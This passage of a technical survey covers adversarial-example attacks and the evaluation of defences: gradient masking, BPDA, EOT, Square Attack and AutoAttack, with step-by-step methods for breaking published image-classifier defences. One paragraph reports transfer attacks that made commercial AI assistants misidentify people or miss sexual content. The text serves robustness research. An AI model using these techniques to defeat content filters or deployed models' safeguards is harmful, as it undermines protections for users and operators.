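With the new loss, both curves look as they should. The network trained on the larger set has no robustness at any of these budgets. The one trained on plain bubbles still scores 100% at 8/255, the same figure the broken attack happened to give. But that network isn't a practical alternative, because its accuracy was only about 79% on a test set that included borderline marks.

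### When a masked model passes

The ballot readers clearly failed the checks, but gradient masking is harder to notice when it weakens an attack without stopping it. Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs of masking may not cover every case, yet later papers began to treat passing the checks as proof that a defence doesn't mask its gradients.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values, and learns during adversarial training how much to add. The paper that proposed it reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues compared networks with and without the noise, using ten steps of PGD and five restarts, but did not repeat the original paper's checks.

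On 100 ImageNet categories, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 without noise had 50.9% accuracy under attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adding noise to the weights seemed to raise this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. The same reversal occurred in all 16 tested combinations of noise type, budget and architecture.

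Such a defence could pass because the signs compare one attack with another. Even with a noisy gradient, PGD can still beat FGSM and black-box attacks, and can succeed every time when the perturbation size is unlimited. The signs therefore detect an attack that has stopped working, but they may miss one that is only weakened.

In Gomes's results, the network trained with clipped gradients is an even clearer case. Its accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack at 8/255, yet its other figures are in the right order. PGD lowered its accuracy further than FGSM did, and much further than SPSA, which left 41.0%. Doubling the budget cut accuracy under PGD to 4.0%, and removing the limit cut it to zero. Adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, as Popovic and colleagues recommend, would probably not help with this network, because it isn't random.

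### Two checklists from 2026

Papers still cite the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence doesn't mask gradients. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a small module, A3, that rescales some of the internal values of adversarially trained networks. They argue that A3 doesn't mask gradients because PGD gets stronger with more steps and with a larger budget, and because the black-box attack in AutoAttack is weaker than the white-box ones. They did not report an attack with an unlimited budget or a random search.

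These checks establish that the gradient is of some use to an attacker, but they don't measure how much a defence improves robustness. On CIFAR-10, A3 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, from 49.1% to 58.7%, but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack, from 44.3% to 47.3%.

In a more revealing experiment, Gonçalves and colleagues trained a network with the module and switched the module off for testing. Accuracy dropped by 7.1 points under PGD but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack. So at test time the module seems mainly to hinder PGD. Training with it may bring a small real gain in robustness, which could be tested with an attack designed for the module.

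Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report that their network, built from units that behave like coupled oscillators, kept 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without any adversarial training. They measured this with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, averaging over 20 draws. As evidence against gradient masking, they point out that accuracy under PGD falls steadily from 79.8% with 10 steps to 76.1% with 100, and that Square Attack, a black-box method, leaves accuracy at 81.8%, higher than the white-box attacks do.

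But they also ran a transfer attack, which lowered robust accuracy to 70.6%. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, without any knowledge of the oscillator network, worked better than AutoAttack with full access to it. This is the fifth sign on the list above, and the gap of 6 points is far larger than the variation between their training runs (a standard deviation of 0.76). The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 71%, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further. The white-box attacks evidently missed many adversarial examples, and Square Attack's failure to beat them shows only that it was weaker than the transfer attack.

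### Following PGD step by step

An evaluator can also record every point that PGD passes through and check the record for signs that the attack has failed. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) studied which parts of this record reflect robustness. It used three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule recorded 20 steps of PGD from one random start for 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

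The average loss rose similarly for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.4% and 68.2%, so Durgule concluded that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a network is. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy at that budget, 73.0% and 75.3%, so we should expect similar curves.

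Durgule measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients at successive steps. At the first step, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust network, trained at 0.2. A gradient that changes direction is therefore not proof of masking.

Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changed separated the networks best. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, the network trained at 0.1 failed at widely varying steps, and the network trained at 0.2 kept its original label for many images through all 20 steps. This measure partly duplicates robust accuracy, which counts the images that survive to the end. The study also included no masked network, on which images would survive to the last step too. The step counts do help in deciding how long to run an attack, since it should run for longer if labels are still changing in the final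 steps.

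## Recovering a usable gradient

Athalye and colleagues described three ways to fix a failing attack, one for each kind of obfuscated gradient. The attacker can replace a step that has no useful derivative, average over the defence's random choices, or search over different variables when the defence runs a long loop.

### Replacing a step on the backward pass

Many defences process an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and steps such as rounding or compression block the gradient. BPDA runs the real defence forwards to get the classifier's output, then substitutes a smooth function for the blocking step when computing the gradient.

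Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the classifier labels the image "cat" when the score 4(0.65 − r) is positive, where r is the rounded value. A pixel value of x = 0.62 rounds to r = 0.6 and gives a score of 0.2. Small changes to x leave r at 0.6, so the true gradient of the score with respect to x is zero.

BPDA keeps the rounding on the forward pass. On the backward pass it treats the rounding as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged and so has a slope of 1. The gradient becomes −4 × 1 = −4, which tells the attacker to raise x. Two steps of 0.02 are enough:

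| | x | Rounded x | Score | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −4 |
| After step 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −4 |
| After step 2 | 0.66 | 0.7 | −0.2 | – |

The first step doesn't change the score at all, so an attack that stopped when it made no progress would have given up there.

In general, if g is the processing step and L is the loss of the classifier behind it, the attacker uses

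∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇L, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker should use the substitute only on the backward pass, because using it on the forward pass would mean attacking a different classifier. For example, suppose the score is changed to 4(0.62 − r) and the attack starts from x = 0.61. On a copy without rounding, the score is already negative at x = 0.63, so the attack counts as a success and stops there. The real classifier rounds 0.63 to 0.6 and still has a score of 0.08. An attacker who runs the real rounding on the forward pass sees that 0.63 fails and continues until x passes 0.65. The real forward pass also supplies the values at which backpropagation evaluates the rest of the network, so only the replaced step is approximate. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both directions, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer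 encoding, another defence.

The identity works only if the step's output stays close to its input. If a defence inverted the image before rounding it, turning 0.62 into 0.38 and then 0.4, the identity would give every slope the wrong sign, and the attacker would need to use 1 − x instead. For a step deep inside a network, the attacker looks for any differentiable function that approximates it, and can replace several steps at once. BPDA can also help when a derivative exists but is misleading, as with the smooth front end that Boytsov and colleagues studied.

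BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary gradient descent, since each step follows a slightly wrong gradient. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) warn in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that BPDA makes many attacks worse unless the attacker applies it very carefully. An evaluator should therefore run the attack with and without BPDA.

### Averaging over random choices

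If a defence transforms each input at random, a change that fools the classifier under one transformation may fail under the next. The attacker knows the distribution of the transformations but not which one the defence will draw. EOT therefore raises the average loss over all of them. Let t be one transformation and E the average over the defence's distribution. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

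∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

where the sum covers k transformations, drawn afresh at every step. Athalye and others had introduced the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) for a different purpose, to make adversarial examples that still work when the viewing angle changes.

In the earlier example of a noisy slope, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, the average of k independent draws still has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is only 10/√k. The average therefore has the right sign more often as k grows:

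| Draws per step | Standard deviation of the average | Right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 62% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 98% |

Over 100 signed steps with one draw each, the value moves only about 8 steps in the right direction on balance, and chance variation of about 10 steps can easily wipe this out. With 100 draws per step it moves about 68 steps, at 100 times the cost. (Both figures ignore the projection back into the budget.)

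Expectation over Transformation (EOT) suits any defence that makes new random choices for each input. If the random transformation also lacks a derivative, the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to estimate a gradient for each random draw, then average the estimates.

### Searching over different variables

Some defences run an optimisation loop that moves the input towards a set of natural-looking images before classifying it. Backpropagation through every pass of the loop can make the gradient vanish or explode. Reparameterisation avoids this by searching only among images that the loop leaves alone. If g is the loop, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h such that

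g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

and searches over z instead of the pixel values.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, and the loop takes 50 small steps towards the nearest image in which they are equal, so that (0.3, 0.5) becomes (0.4, 0.4). If the attacker sets h(z) = (z, z), every candidate already has equal values and the loop doesn't change it. The attacker can then compute the gradient of L(z, z) with respect to z by backpropagating once through the classifier, skipping the loop. The candidate must also stay close to the original image, so the attacker adds the distance between them to the objective.

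This works only if the real loop leaves h(z) unchanged. An imperfect search may move the image to another point, which the classifier labels correctly again.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these repairs on the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that were claimed, but not proven, to be robust to white-box attacks. They left out two papers with certified defences and the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues, which was claimed to be secure only against black-box attacks. They included a method for detecting adversarial examples, although its creators had not proposed it as a defence.

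They used each paper's norm and perturbation budget, and gave the attacker white-box access to everything except the outcomes of the defence's random choices. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet they attacked 1,000 random images, each with a random target label. Each attack ran until it converged, which took 100 to 10,000 steps.

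Athalye and colleagues wrote their own versions of the defences for the study, at a time when complete source code was available for only four of the nine. They said in a conference talk that they guarded against mistakes by first reproducing each paper's claim with its original, weaker attack, and by showing their results to the paper's authors. They still missed one mistake, in their version of stochastic activation pruning.

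The table shows the remaining accuracy. The ℓ2 budgets are scaled by image size, so they aren't comparable with the ℓ2 distances given earlier.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Repair | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, 0.005 (ℓ2) | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | EOT | 0% |
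| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | EOT | 0%, later corrected |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 (ℓ2) | BPDA | 55% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | None needed | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 (ℓ∞) | None needed | 15% |

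Several of the papers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the defence alone. Athalye and colleagues usually didn't test the combination.

### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, digit k is 1 if the value is greater than k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Brighter pixels get more ones, like the rising column in a thermometer. They wanted to make the network less linear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples. A change from 0.66 to 0.69 doesn't change the encoding, but a change from 0.69 to 0.71 flips the seventh digit.

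Ordinary PGD can't search over inputs made of zeros and ones, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack for such inputs, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), and used seven steps of it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under this attack. With adversarial training, accuracy was about 80%, compared with the 50% they gave as the previous best.

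In the paper's own results, an attack that ignored the encoding was more effective than one designed for it, which was a warning sign. Adversarial examples computed on an adversarially trained network without the encoding lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67%.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a substitute in which digit k rises gradually:

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

The substitute is zero until x reaches k/10 and then rises with a slope of 1. Rounding every positive result up to 1 gives back the real encoding. The published formula rounds down, presumably by mistake, since that would turn every digit into zero. For a pixel value of 0.66, the substitute has a slope of 1 at the first six digits and 0 at the other four, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the network's gradients with respect to the first six.

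This attack reduced the ordinarily trained network to 1% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, no better than a network without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues then tested the adversarially trained version and confirmed its 80% accuracy under LS-PGA. BPDA lowered that accuracy to 30%, while an adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had made the network less robust because LS-PGA was too weak an attack to train against. The same problem later affected k-winners-take-all.

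### Transformed and resized images

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove adversarial changes before classification. They tested five transformations on ImageNet:

- averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops, each enlarged to full size
- reducing each pixel value to 3 bits, or eight possible levels
- JPEG compression
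- total variance minimisation, which discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest
- image quilting, which reassembles the picture from 5 × 5 patches taken from a database of a million patches from unaltered images

They considered the last two the strongest because both were random and hard to differentiate, properties they argued a good transformation should have. Their best defences stopped 60% of attacks by someone who had the network's weights but didn't know about the transformation. They had hoped to withstand a much stronger attacker, one with information about the defence.

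EOT was enough for the random crops, and BPDA with the identity was enough for the 3-bit reduction and JPEG compression. Total variance minimisation and quilting needed both. The attack then produced the chosen wrong label every time, even when it could change the image by only 1% of the image's ℓ2 norm, the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The strongest defences had originally kept more than 60% accuracy at that budget. Guo and colleagues say quilting may do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

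*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) described a defence that relied on randomness alone. It enlarged each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then placed it at a random position within a black 331 × 331 frame. This allowed 12,528 combinations of size and position. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second among 107 entries in a public competition in 2017.

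Xie and colleagues thought it "computationally impossible" to attack all the patterns at once, so their strongest attacker used 21 fixed ones. Against the Inception-v3 network, the Carlini–Wagner attack left 0.6% accuracy on those 21 patterns but 62.9% on patterns drawn at random, because the changes it found for the fixed patterns didn't carry over to others. FGSM with a budget of 10/255 did better, leaving 32.8%. This looks like the warning sign of a one-step attack beating an iterative one, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works and so ends close to the decision boundary.

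EOT doesn't need to cover all 12,528 patterns because it draws new ones at every step, which prevents the search from producing a change that works only for a fixed few. Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten. Even so, their attack produced the target label for every image and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

### Activation pruning and a mistake in the attack

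*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) put the randomness inside the network. At each layer, the defence makes r random draws from the activations, choosing large ones more often, and sets any activation that it never draws to zero. If an activation makes up a share p of the layer's total absolute value, it survives with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ

and the defence divides each survivor by q to make up for the losses.

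In a layer with the activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares of the total are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With r = 4 draws, the largest activation survives 87% of the time and the smallest 34%. With r = 8, these rise to 98% and 57%, so more draws mean less randomness and a weaker defence. Very small activations have a survival probability q close to zero, and dividing by q made the gradients explode until Athalye and colleagues corrected for this.

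The original evaluation of the defence used only a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step, and accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

But they had tested the wrong version of the defence. Dhillon, one of its creators, and Carlini, who had written the faulty code, explained the error in their erratum. The real defence averages its output over many random passes, but Carlini's code used only one. To keep clean accuracy at around 83%, he had also doubled r to twice the width of the layer, which weakened the defence. With the recommended r and an average over 100 passes, the original attack failed, producing the chosen label for fewer than half of the images even after more than 10,000 steps.

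Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of masking. Adversarial examples computed on the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time, more often than the white-box attack did. They therefore used BPDA, with pruning on the forward pass and none on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031. The 2018 study's conclusion therefore stands for this defence, although the error in its evidence went uncorrected for more than two years. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because the code for both papers had been released. They thought the need for a different r should have alerted them to it earlier.

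### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) tries to clean images with PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable each pixel value is, given the values before it. It works through the image row by row and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16/255 of the original. Song and colleagues had found that adversarial examples tend to be improbable images, and they expected the cleaned versions to be easier to classify. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and perturbations of up to 8/255, they reported 46% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. The best combination with adversarial training reached 70%.

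They tried to attack the whole system by unrolling the cleaning process into one very deep differentiable network, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged. The attack also took about ten hours for 100 images. They saw this as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find, but invited others to try.

BPDA avoids both problems because it never differentiates through the cleaning process. It treats cleaning as the identity function on the backward pass, which is reasonable because the cleaned image can't differ from the input by more than 16/255 in any value. Each step still has to clean the image once. PixelDefend processed about 3.6 images per second on one graphics card, so 100 steps would take around half a minute per image. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially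 trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone. Later defences have returned to cleaning images this way, with more powerful generative models.

### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN also replaces the input with a more natural image. It uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a short list of random numbers z into a realistic picture. To classify an image x, the defence uses gradient descent from several random starts to search for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, then classifies G(z). Its creators claimed robustness on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. They attacked it by differentiating through the whole search. With no limit on the change to the image, this fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%, which shows that the attack wasn't working.

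Athalye and colleagues first tested whether the idea could work with a perfect search. They used reparameterisation with h = G, so every candidate was an image the generator could produce, and ran 50,000 steps per image. They found an adversarial example for every image, at an average ℓ2 distance about 1.46 times what the undefended classifier required. A perfect search would return each of these adversarial examples unchanged, and the classifier would misclassify it.

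The real defence withstood this attack because its imperfect search replaced the adversarial images with other generator outputs, which no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real defence using BPDA, replacing the search with the identity function on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 55%, with scaled ℓ2 distances of up to 0.0051, or about 4 in ordinary ℓ2 distance. The average for the undefended classifier was 1.45 in ordinary ℓ2 distance.

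Defense-GAN was therefore only partly broken. The 0% result applies to an idealised version of the defence, and the 55% result to the version its creators built. Since the first attack failed only because the search was inexact, part of the remaining accuracy seems to come from that flaw, and a more accurate search might weaken the defence. Reparameterisation didn't break any complete defence in the study, but it showed that restricting the classifier to natural-looking images isn't enough to remove adversarial examples.

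### A detector based on distances

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how crowded the space around an image is. For an image with distances r₁, …, rₖ to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images, the estimate is

LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ)]

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a value of about 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 7.1. The detector computes this value at each layer of the network, using distances between activations. Existing attacks produced images with unusually high values, and the detector learned to flag those images.

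"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" tested its detector against an attack that also tried to lower the LID score, and the attack never succeeded. The gradient shows how the distances to the current neighbours change, but the set of neighbours changes as the image moves, so following the gradient doesn't reliably lower the score.

Athalye and colleagues needed none of the three repairs here. They ignored the detector and looked for adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. At a budget of 0.015, these examples reduced accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The study's main table lists 5% accuracy at the larger budget of 0.031, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. High LID therefore seems to be a feature of certain attacks, not of adversarial examples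 in general.

### The two claims that stood

Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below what was claimed in two papers, both based on adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training first trains one network and computes adversarial examples on it with an iterative attack. It then trains a second network on these and on single-step examples, which take less computation, with a penalty for giving an image and its adversarial version different logits. The claim for this method survived because the paper had reported its low accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack at a perturbation budget of 0.015. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70% accuracy at the same budget.

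Mądry and colleagues had already run all five checks for obfuscated gradients on their own defence. Athalye and colleagues noted that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gave little protection against changes measured in other norms. In their talk, they suggested that anyone who wanted a challenge try to break the Mądry defence on CIFAR-10 or Defense-GAN on MNIST.

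## Attacks without gradients, and standard attack suites

BPDA and EOT work only if the evaluator has correctly guessed what is wrong with the gradient. An attack that never computes a gradient doesn't require that guess, so it is a useful check. If it finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the gradient was misleading. The evaluator learns less if the attack finds none, because gradient-free attacks have their own weaknesses.

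### Transfer from a substitute

A transfer attack needs a substitute, another model for the same task whose gradients the attacker can compute. The attacker runs PGD on the substitute and submits the altered images to the defended model. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between most kinds of network in their collection, but poorly from robust networks to ordinary ones. The best substitute is often the defended model itself with the defence removed, as with the smooth front end and stochastic activation pruning.

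When a transfer attack succeeds, the defended model misclassifies the images, which is strong evidence against the defence. But a separately trained substitute may make different mistakes from the defended model, so a failed transfer is only weak evidence that the defence works, as the tests of k-WTA showed.

Transfer attacks can work well even when the attacker knows almost nothing about the target. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on public CLIP models, which match pictures to text, and sent the resulting images to commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The images made six such systems misidentify people or miss sexual content in 22% to 100% of attempts. Images designed to make a model break its rules transfer less reliably than images designed to make it misidentify what they show.

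### Estimates from scores

A score-based attack needs the model's probabilities or logits but no substitute. The simplest kind estimates the gradient by finite differences, comparing the loss slightly above and slightly below each pixel value:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + αeᵢ) − L(x − αeᵢ)] / 2α

Here eᵢ changes only value i. One estimate for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, and the attacker needs a new estimate for every step. Boytsov and colleagues reduced the number of queries by changing a block of values together. With blocks of 48 values, an estimate would take 128 queries.

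Other attacks move all the values at once in m random directions uⱼ, and average the results:

g ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ [(L(x + μuⱼ) − L(x)) / μ] uⱼ

SPSA, the black-box attack in Gomes's tests, is similar. It sets each entry of u to +1 or −1 at random and queries the model on both sides of x.

A finite difference can get past some masking because it compares the classifier's outputs at two separate points. The earlier defence that rounds to multiples of 16 gives pixel values of 117 and 119 the same result, but 110 and 126 different ones. If the step is too small, the estimate is as useless as the true gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, point out that masking often affects attacks that use such estimates too.

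### Attacks that see only the label

Some systems return only a label, without any scores. The Boundary Attack works on these systems by starting from an image that the model already misclassifies and moving it towards the original, correctly classified image in small random steps. It undoes any step that brings back the correct label, so the image stays misclassified as it gets closer to the original.

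HopSkipJump uses queries more efficiently. It uses binary search to find a point on the decision boundary between the misclassified image and the original. It then queries random points nearby, uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces, takes a step in that direction and repeats the search. Neither attack uses scores, so saturated or falsified scores don't affect it. But a label carries much less information than a set of scores, so these attacks usually need more queries than score-based attacks.

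### Square Attack

Random search doesn't estimate a gradient. It proposes a random change and keeps it only if the loss improves. The Square Attack is the best-known example, and its ℓ∞ version works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour up or down by the full ε at random.
2. Take the side length of the next square from a fixed schedule.
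3. Place the square at a random position. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and set every value in the square to its original plus that amount, clipped to between 0 and 1.
4. Query the model. Keep the square if it lowers the margin between the true class's score and the highest other score. Otherwise, restore the previous values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the queries run out.

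The user chooses what share of the image the first square covers. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. With a starting share of 5% and a 224 × 224 pixel image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels a side to 3.

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 patches, while a 3 × 12 rectangle with the same area contains only 10. On an undefended ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, and 339 when Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random.

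They attacked three undefended ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and at most 10,000 queries per image. The query counts cover only the successful attacks:

| Network | Failed attacks | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the starting stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

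Robust networks take far more queries to attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues used up to a million queries per image, in 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The attack reduced the network's accuracy to 88.25%, almost the same as the 88.13% from the best white-box attack known at the time.

Square Attack is most useful on models that mask their gradients. On the MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing, PGD needed 10,000 restarts to lower accuracy to 4.1%. One run of Square Attack lowered it to 6.1%, while Bandits, an attack that estimates the gradient from scores, lowered it only to 33.3%. On the network trained with logit squeezing, one run of Square Attack lowered accuracy to 2.6%, below the 5.0% PGD reached with all its restarts.

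### Defences that mislead queries

Some defences are designed for models behind an online service, where attackers can only send queries. Several add random noise to the input or the output. Random logit scaling (RLS) multiplies the logits by a random number. An attacker can average out much of this randomness by sending extra queries. Another defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), adjusts the scores so that, in places, following the slope of the loss leads the attacker in the wrong direction.

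Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, proposed a deterministic version of this idea, the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD). It leaves the classifier alone and alters the probabilities that it returns. Let f be the gap between the two largest true probabilities, and f̃ the same gap in the returned ones. GCD looks for returned probabilities ỹ, close to the true ones y, that minimise

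∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x), subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

If the product is negative, a step along the slope that the attacker observes widens the true gap instead of narrowing it. The defence adds about 15% to the running time but doesn't change clean accuracy, because it always keeps the top label. Javeri and colleagues set ξ to 0.5, yet the distance averaged 0.58 on ImageNet and reached 1.25, probably because GCD rescales the probabilities after optimising them. Anyone who relies on the model's confidence scores would notice changes of this size.

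GCD cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 network, with the attack limited to 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, GCD cut the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA cut it further, to 26.7%.

Javeri and colleagues then ran two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16, both built on Square Attack. The first used EOT to average ten outputs per query and succeeded on 24.0% of images. The second, Pendulum, which reverses the search direction when progress stalls, succeeded on 30.1% against GCD and 40.5% against AAA.

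These tests are weak evidence of how well GCD resists an attacker who understands it. The defence isn't random, so averaging ten of its outputs for the same input gains nothing. The table of adaptive results doesn't give the norm, but if the budget was the same as before, both adaptive attacks did worse than plain Square Attack.

Javeri and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how often random search wrongly accepts or rejects a step. For very small steps, the bound is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the true gradient and the one the attacker sees. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25° to 28°, which gives a bound of roughly one wrong decision in seven. Square Attack takes large steps, so its error rate may be higher, but a search that usually decides correctly might well succeed with more than 1,000 queries. GCD also gives no protection against label-only or transfer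 attacks, because it doesn't change the labels.

### AutoAttack

Running several attacks still leaves the evaluator to choose the steps, restarts and losses for each, and a poor choice makes a defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks in order:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
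3. FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which looks for the smallest change that produces one of those nine labels. It treats the nearby decision boundary as flat, steps onto it and pulls the result back towards the original image.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed on, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. APGD adjusts its step size automatically, and Croce and Hein kept the remaining settings the same for every dataset and model.

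They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported for all but one, and the exception differed by only 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. These five results show why the mixture of attacks matters (all are on CIFAR-10 except the last):

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
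|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| A replacement for the softmax loss | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

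Cross-entropy APGD barely affected the third network, which had no robustness. FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-WTA network. DLR was the most dependable loss. Across all 49 models, APGD with DLR never did more than 12 points worse than the best single attack.

On ordinary robust models, the last two attacks in the suite, FAB and Square Attack, add little. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran the suite on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with some attacks switched off. Against one adversarially trained network, the two APGD attacks succeeded on 32.2% of images. Adding FAB and Square Attack left that figure unchanged and raised the average number of passes through the model from 1,440 to 6,683 per image. Against a network with obfuscated gradients, however, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. It therefore seems worth keeping even if it usually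 adds nothing, because evaluators rarely know in advance whether a model obfuscates its gradients.

### Where AutoAttack fails

Randomness in a model interferes with both the gradient attacks in AutoAttack and Square Attack. Square Attack compares two losses, and the comparison becomes unreliable if the model changes between queries. AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised models, in which APGD averages 20 gradients per step. In Croce and Hein's own tests, this version lowered the reported accuracy in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven. But the released version contains only gradient attacks, so it provides no gradient-free check if the gradient is masked.

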